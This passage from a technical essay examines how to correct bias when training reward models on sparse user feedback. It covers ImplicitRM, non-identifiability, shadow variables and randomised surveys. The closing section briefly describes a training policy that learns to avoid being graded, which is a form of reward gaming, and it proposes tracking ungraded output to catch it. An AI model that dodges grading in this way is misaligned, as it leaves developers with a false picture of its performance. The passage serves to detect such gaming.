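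ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, although another method had a lower average absolute error on two of them. Plain propensity weighting did worse on HelpSteer than no correction. Propensity weighting needs confirmed negatives, so the researchers had to label cases without feedback as negative before applying it, and the weights can't correct errors in those labels.

The two weakened versions of ImplicitRM are meant to show that each part of the method helps. One assumes that no silent user is satisfied, so w is 0 for every silent case and the loss becomes the same as that of the baseline, which treats silence as negative. This version and the baseline should therefore perform alike, but they scored 0.24 and 0.12 on HelpSteer. On each dataset, this version kept more than half of ImplicitRM's gain over the baseline. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from something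 other than the correction, perhaps a difference in training settings.

The researchers also used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train two chatbots. Using ImplicitRM instead of treating silence as negative raised the 7-billion-parameter chatbot's safety score from 84% to 93% on HarmBench, from 90% to 97% on StrongReject and from 77% to 88% on WildGuardMix. The 4-billion-parameter chatbot's score rose by 6 to 9 points on each benchmark. An AI judge gave these scores and counted every refusal as safe, so a chatbot that refused everything would have scored 100%. The researchers report no test on harmless requests.

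### Unbiased if the shares are right

The paper proves that ImplicitRM's loss is unbiased when the estimated group shares equal the true ones. But the shares depend on s and a, which the method is meant to find.

For each kind of reply, the log shows only how often feedback arrives. A rate of 1.6% could mean that 80% of users are satisfied and 2% of them are willing to give feedback (0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016), or that 16% are satisfied and 10% of them are willing to give feedback (0.16 × 0.10 = 0.016). About 80% of the silent users are satisfied in the first case, and about 15% in the second.

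Training can't correct a wrong guess. If the networks start from the second explanation, the average weight on "satisfied" is

0.016 × 1 + 0.984 × 0.146 = 0.16

which confirms the 16% they started with. Starting from the first explanation confirms 80% in the same way. Both predict the log perfectly, and more data of the same kind would not help.

Statisticians call such quantities non-identifiable, meaning that different values produce exactly the same data. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) calls separating the two factors "clearly impossible in general". It proves that if both factors follow logistic curves with different coefficients, the data determine the two curves but not which one is satisfaction. The paper therefore adds an assumption about which has the larger coefficients. ImplicitRM's two networks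 have the same design and input, so fitting the feedback rate alone can't show which one represents satisfaction either.

ImplicitRM probably recovered the labels so well because its simulation made the task easier than it would be with real users. Each response had a single true label, so s was always 0 or 1. The feedback rate on responses with s = 1 is then a, which a model can learn from the responses that get feedback most often. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) similarly shows that the problem is solvable if each group with the same propensity includes some examples that are certain to be positive. But when 80% of users like a reply and 20% don't, the reply is not certain to be positive.

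The simulation also left out the selection bias that ImplicitRM was designed to correct. It based the chance that a user would act on the true label alone, then hid or revealed labels at random to reach a chosen rate. Every satisfying response was therefore equally likely to get feedback, as the standard positive-unlabelled loss assumes. The simulation had no equivalent of a warm farewell, which draws reactions from satisfied users more often than a plain answer does. The researchers conclude from the frozen-network test that users' willingness to give feedback varies between responses, but freezing the network at the wrong constant would also lower the score.

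The tests covered cases in which 10% to 90% of satisfied users gave feedback. Meta's chatbot got hearts on about 0.1% of its messages, far below that range.

### Information that can separate the two factors

One correction uses a variable that affects whether people react but not whether they are satisfied, such as the size of the feedback button. Suppose a chatbot shows long replies with a large button and short ones with a small button, and 6% of long replies and 2% of short ones get a "like". The operator then shows some randomly chosen short replies with the large button, and 8% of them get a "like". The large button therefore quadruples the rate for short replies. If it does the same for long replies, only 1.5% of them would get a "like" with the small button, so short replies do better when both have the same button.

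In *Identifiability Matters*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) work out when relevance can be recovered from a search engine's click log, where users click a result only if they see it and find it relevant. Two positions on the page are linked if the same result has appeared in both. Relevance can be recovered, up to a constant factor, only if a chain of these links connects every position to every other.

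In a simulation with two unconnected sets of positions, one standard method predicted clicks almost perfectly, but the correlation between its relevance estimates and true relevance was 0.71. Moving one result to a position in the other set, and collecting enough clicks there, raised the correlation to 1.00. Chen and colleagues found 2,900 unconnected sets in a real search log when they counted both position and type of result.

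In *Unidentified and Confounded?*, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) prove that similar results in different positions can replace exact swaps if the relevance model changes smoothly from one result to the next. They also warn that when the model describes user behaviour poorly, the existing ranking can amplify its errors.

For a chatbot, this approach removes only the effect of what the operator varies. Varying the button measures the button's effect, but a farewell encourages users to react with a heart whichever button they see. The text of a reply affects both users' satisfaction and their willingness to react, so the search-engine results don't apply to that part of the problem.

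A shadow variable is related to satisfaction, but once satisfaction is known, it doesn't help predict who reacts. According to *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (2015), a binary shadow variable is enough when the outcome is also binary.

Suppose a coding assistant's log shows whether the code in each reply ran, and users can press thumbs up or thumbs down.

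| | Replies | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code ran | 5,000 | 90 | 50 |
| Code failed | 5,000 | 40 | 300 |

Let each thumbs up stand for u satisfied users and each thumbs down for d dissatisfied ones. If u and d are the same in both rows, then

90u + 50d = 5,000

40u + 300d = 5,000

The solution is u = 50 and d = 10, so 130 × 50 = 6,500 users, or 65%, were satisfied, compared with only 27% of the users who reacted. The method needs both buttons because thumbs up alone would leave more unknowns than equations.

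The assumption fails if, for example, dissatisfied users react more often when the code crashed than when it ran but did the wrong thing. If they reacted twice as often after a crash, the second row would have 600 thumbs down, and the estimate would be 69% instead of 65%. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) uses shadow variables to evaluate policies in reinforcement learning when records break off for reasons related to the unseen outcome. *Identification, Doubly Robust Estimation, and Semiparametric Efficiency Theory of Nonignorable Missing Data* (2015) points out that without such a variable, assuming a particular formula for the missingness may not help.

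### Filling the gap with background knowledge

A developer may have a rough idea of how often people press feedback buttons. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested how much this knowledge helps correct the bias. They took 10,232 UltraFeedback responses across 18 topics, with 62.5% of the responses counted as good, and simulated users who reacted more often to bad ones. For each topic, the log gives two rates, thumbs up and thumbs down, but there are three unknowns: the share of good responses and the reaction rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users.

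The estimate from the raw ratings was that 26% of the responses were good. Four statistical models that lacked firm information about reaction rates missed the true figure by 22 to 33 points. A fifth model assumed that satisfied users react about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as often, and allowed for error in both values. It estimated 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. The interval contained the true value in all 50 repetitions with new simulated users.

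The model succeeded partly because its assumed values were close to the simulated ones. The simulation drew satisfied users' reaction rates evenly from 2% to 12%, an average of 7%. When satisfied and dissatisfied users reacted equally often, the model's assumption that they differed put it off by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the raw ratings.

For a real product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest using overall feedback rates to set the reaction rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users, assuming that half of users are satisfied. If 5% of replies get a thumbs up and 10% a thumbs down, satisfied users would react 10% of the time and dissatisfied users 20%. But dividing the 5% by 10% gives a satisfaction rate of 50%, and any other feedback rates would give the same result. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that the procedure is not circular because it leaves wide margins around both reaction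 rates. The margins do make the interval reflect uncertainty about those rates, but for a single group of replies the central estimate is still the assumed 50%.

Their results also show that a model can fit the log well and still estimate quality poorly. The model with background knowledge and a simpler one predicted the feedback counts about equally well, but their quality estimates were off by 8 and 26 points, respectively.

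### What the log can show without assumptions

Even without assumptions about silent users, the data limit what the satisfaction rate could be. In the earlier example of plain answers, 1.6% of replies got a thumbs up, 2.0% a thumbs down and 96.4% no reaction. Satisfaction is therefore between 1.6%, if every silent user was dissatisfied, and 98%, if they were all satisfied. The gap between the limits always equals the share of silent users, so collecting more of the same data doesn't narrow it. For warm farewells, with 6% thumbs up and 2% thumbs down, the range is 6% to 98%. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so we can't tell from the log alone which kind of reply people prefer.

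A sensitivity analysis shows how the answer changes as an assumption varies. Suppose dissatisfied users are k times as likely as satisfied users to react. The true odds of satisfaction are then k times the recorded odds.

| k | Satisfied with plain answers | Satisfied with warm farewells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 60% |
| 1 | 44% | 75% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 80% | 94% |
| 10 | 89% | 97% |

Warm farewells rank higher in every row because each row uses the same k for both kinds of reply. In the example, the true values of k were 5 for plain answers and 0.5 for farewells, which gives 80% for plain answers and 60% for farewells. The ranking reverses when k for plain answers is more than 3.75 times k for farewells. A developer can't calculate that ratio from the log, but may have a view on whether it is plausible.

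### Asking randomly chosen users

An operator can avoid most of these assumptions by choosing at random whom to ask. If 1,000 randomly chosen users all answer and 80% are satisfied, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.013

or 1.3 points. Asking 500 users about plain answers and 500 about warm farewells would put the 20-point difference about seven standard errors from zero. Millions of voluntary reactions could not settle the same question.

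Some products already sample this way. Kapa's *User satisfaction*, a manual page for a question-answering tool, says each question has a 4% chance of triggering a survey, after which the user gets no more surveys for 30 days. The pause makes heavy users' questions less likely to be sampled. Someone who asks one question a month has a 4% chance of being surveyed about it, while someone who asks 100 gets about one survey, or 1% per question. Kapa could correct for this with weights because it set the rule and therefore knows the propensities.

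Anthropic's *Data usage* describes a short survey in the company's programming tool, Claude Code. A setting controls how often the survey appears. The tool records when a user chooses "Dismiss", which distinguishes users who declined to answer from those who were never asked. Anthropic does not use the answers for training, so they can only measure satisfaction.

But many people don't answer. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 respond and 480 of them are satisfied. The limits for all 1,000 are then 48% and 88%. If only 20 respond and 16 are satisfied, the limits are 1.6% and 99.6%, no better than the original log. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of users clicked on a one-question survey below a video.

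Pursuing answers from a small sample is therefore better than sending more requests. If 180 of 200 users respond and 144 are satisfied, the limits on the satisfaction rate are 72% and 82%, plus a few points of sampling error. If 5% of 10,000 users respond, the limits are 95 points apart.

Weighting can correct for part of the non-response. *USM* (2024) describes a video service that predicts how likely each user is to submit a survey and gives more weight to answers from people who rarely do. This works if the recorded data explain who answers (missing at random, or MAR). It fails if, among users who otherwise look similar, the annoyed ones are more likely to reply.

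Randomly varying the request gives some information about that. Suppose 30% of users answer a single request and 70% of them are satisfied. With a reminder, sent to a random half, 50% answer and 74% are satisfied. The satisfaction rate among people who answer only when reminded is

(0.50 × 0.74 − 0.30 × 0.70) / 0.20 = 0.80

Reluctant users are more satisfied than eager ones, which suggests that the 50% who never answered may be even more satisfied. This is an extrapolation that no response data can confirm.

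*Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (2024) compared estimates from a method based on repeated requests with known true averages. It concludes that the method is probably better than no correction, but that adding randomised incentives may work better in some cases. Such random variation has to be strong enough to change who answers. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), incentives and two reminders raised the response rate of a survey of researchers from 1.9% to only 4.5%. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) considered using random variations in a voter survey, such as an advance postcard, but these barely affected response, so it used records of repeated contact attempts instead.

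An operator could also pay raters to judge a random sample of replies, which would leave few labels missing. But raters' opinions can differ from those of users, so their labels may not show what users thought of the replies.

A random sample of 1,000 is too small to train most reward models, but it can test one. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend comparing any corrected estimate with a small set of human-judged cases, because the gap measures the remaining bias directly. Random ratings can also supply the propensities for a much larger log, as in the Yahoo! music experiments.

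### Checks during training

When an automatic grader hasn't labeled an output, a developer can often get the missing label later, which isn't an option when a user stays silent. Song and colleagues did this by testing the code from attempts that had run out of budget. Developers could also re-run the grader on a random sample of ungraded outputs to estimate the errors a default introduces.

These corrections require the pipeline to record why each label is missing. It can use separate codes for a grader crash, an unreadable answer, a length limit, a dismissed survey and a user who was never asked. Keeping these codes takes little storage, and the pipeline can still turn each into a number later. The fixes by Cursor and by Song and colleagues both depended on identifying one cause and giving it its own reward. There seems to be no published experiment that trains the same model with and without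 such records, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Retraining a model with different fill values shows whether the default matters. Kozodoi and colleagues ran this kind of test in a loan experiment, and Yu and colleagues ran one comparing zeros with true rewards. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for chatbot users who give no feedback.

A stable result can be falsely reassuring if every blank gets the same value. In the farewell example, no single value below 1 changes the order, but filling the silence after plain answers with 0.8 and after farewells with 0.6 gives 0.79 and 0.61, which reverses it. Analysts should therefore vary the fill value separately for each kind of output the policy could shift towards.

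The share of ungraded output also needs tracking throughout training, because a policy may learn to avoid being graded. Zhou and colleagues' experiments with truncated attempts showed that the average grade alone is not enough. When a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average grade times the share of attempts graded is the proportion of all attempts known to be correct. If that proportion falls while the average grade rises, the policy may be avoiding being graded.

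The overall share of ungraded output can hide a problem in one format or on the hardest tasks, so developers should also calculate the share for each format and for the hardest tasks. No published study seems to have measured how large a rise in ungraded output should prompt a developer to change the reward.
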